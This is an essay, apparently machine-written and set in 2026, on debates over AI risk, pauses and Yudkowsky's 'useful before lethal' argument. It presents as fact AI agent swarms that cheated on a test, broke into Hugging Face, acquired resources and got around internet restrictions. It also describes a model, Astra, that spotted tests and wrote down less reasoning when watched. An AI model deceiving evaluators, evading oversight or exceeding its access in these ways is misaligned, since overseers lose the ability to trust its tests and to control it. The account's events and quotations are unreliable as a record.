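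But the incident is weaker evidence for the book's claim that AI will have alien goals. The goal of scoring well is close to what training rewards, and students have cheated for the same reason. People also discovered the attack, investigated it and tightened their precautions, so they could learn from this failure of alignment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubted that they would always get that chance. In an essay quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he warned that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm "could have caused catastrophic damage". He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

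OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). The tests showed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, detected about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra although the testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

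In September the company again paused work on its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. By 19 November it had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists among that week's new models.

These events make it harder to rely on a plan to use AI up to the lethal level L and then stop. Developers would have to know where L is, and tests may not show them, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested. The pauses were expensive, but they lasted weeks, and the models that followed were more capable.

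### Helping with research and stopping a rival

If any contribution to alignment research makes an AI useful, the evidence of 2026 refutes the claim that useful AI must be able to kill everyone. Chen and colleagues' agents found ways to make models less deceptive, and nobody has given a reason to think those agents could exterminate humanity. In this broad sense, the useful level U is below L, as Christiano predicted in 2022.

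Yudkowsky's narrower claim was that no passively safe AI can stop someone else from building a lethal one. A better way to train honest models doesn't prevent this if the other developer doesn't use it. It would help if it were so cheap that every developer adopted it and it still worked on AI capable enough to be lethal. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, which makes universal adoption easier to imagine, but nobody has tested whether the method works on AI that capable.

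The computer scientist Boaz Barak has described a more direct way for AI to protect the world. According to Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak wants people to keep aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones, so that the misaligned ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. The aligned AIs would raise L by making the world harder to attack. This is a coherent answer to Yudkowsky, since no defender would have to perform a pivotal act. But Barak says the current path won't lead to this outcome. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says he knows of no good way to set or enforce one. If governments could enforce such a cap, they would already have solved much of the problem the pivotal act was meant to solve.

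Weak AI may also have helped by frightening people. OpenAI's agents accidentally produced the kind of demonstration that Ngo had hoped for, and Amodei used it to argue for slower development. So far, the demonstration has affected the statements of AI company heads more than government requirements for the companies.

### How MIRI and its critics read the year

In their anniversary post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien describe agents that coordinated to cheat, acquired resources, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. They borrow the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the swarms as secret AI "civilizations". They also complain that OpenAI was slow to say what had happened and that the truth was worse than its first announcements implied. That complaint matters whatever the agents wanted. The word "civilizations"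 suggests more lasting ambitions than METR's account, in which the agents were mostly trying to understand a test.

MIRI still sees the lack of control over AIs' goals as the main problem. Bensinger told the Los Angeles Times, in *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), that developers know what data they put into AIs but have "very little ability to understand and control what AIs are after". The title refers to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

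The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman draws the opposite lesson from the break-ins. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he argues that security failures can do serious harm without killing everyone, which gives people chances to learn and to stop dangerous projects. Shapira replies that he doesn't see anyone who could stop every AI company. The Hugging Face attack partly supports both views. People stopped it and learned from it, but OpenAI took about a week to find out that the attackers were its own agents.

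Christiano has moved furthest towards MIRI's view of the danger. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as seeing "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Christiano says his most obvious mistake was to expect slower progress, and he now calls for a pause in research on better AI methods until security and alignment catch up. This doesn't contradict his forecast that AI would be useful before it was lethal, but people may have much less time to use its help than he expected when he made that forecast.

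People who read METR's report this way differ in how confident they are. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the chance of such an AI arriving in 2027 is somewhat less than 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as expected rather than merely possible.

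### Proposals to slow down

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories weren't asking for a slowdown yet. Their request resembles MIRI's proposal that governments build an off switch, but the letter is about slowing development and doesn't mention shutting it down.

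Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. He proposed starting with independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democratic countries coordinate, and eventually bringing in China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind supported him. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

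Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the comparison between these evaluators and bank regulators. Bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas an evaluator invited by a company cannot. The White House accord of 29 September has the same weakness. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing.

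| Proposal | What happens to the development of more capable AI | Who makes companies comply |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | It continues while governments prepare ways to slow it | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's September essay | It continues more slowly, with outside evaluators | The companies themselves at first |
| White House accord | It continues under company controls and audits | Nobody |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | It stops worldwide for a long time | Governments, by force as a last resort |

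All three 2026 proposals are less demanding than the six-month pause that Yudkowsky rejected as too little in 2023. Four days after Amodei's essay, Yudkowsky and Soares marked the book's anniversary by giving away a thousand copies and writing that "we need all hands on deck".

Amodei made his disagreement with them explicit in a second essay on 30 November, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, and he believes people can build it safely. He also says that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

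In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for something similar, but if China were determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

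Christiano adds a practical reason to pause early. If a company stops only after building a dangerous model, someone may steal it, and the company will then be in a close race with a less careful rival. He doubts that current security could prevent such a theft. If the lethal level on the invented scale is 50, a thief who takes a model at 35 has much more work left than one who takes a model at 49. Better security would weaken this argument.
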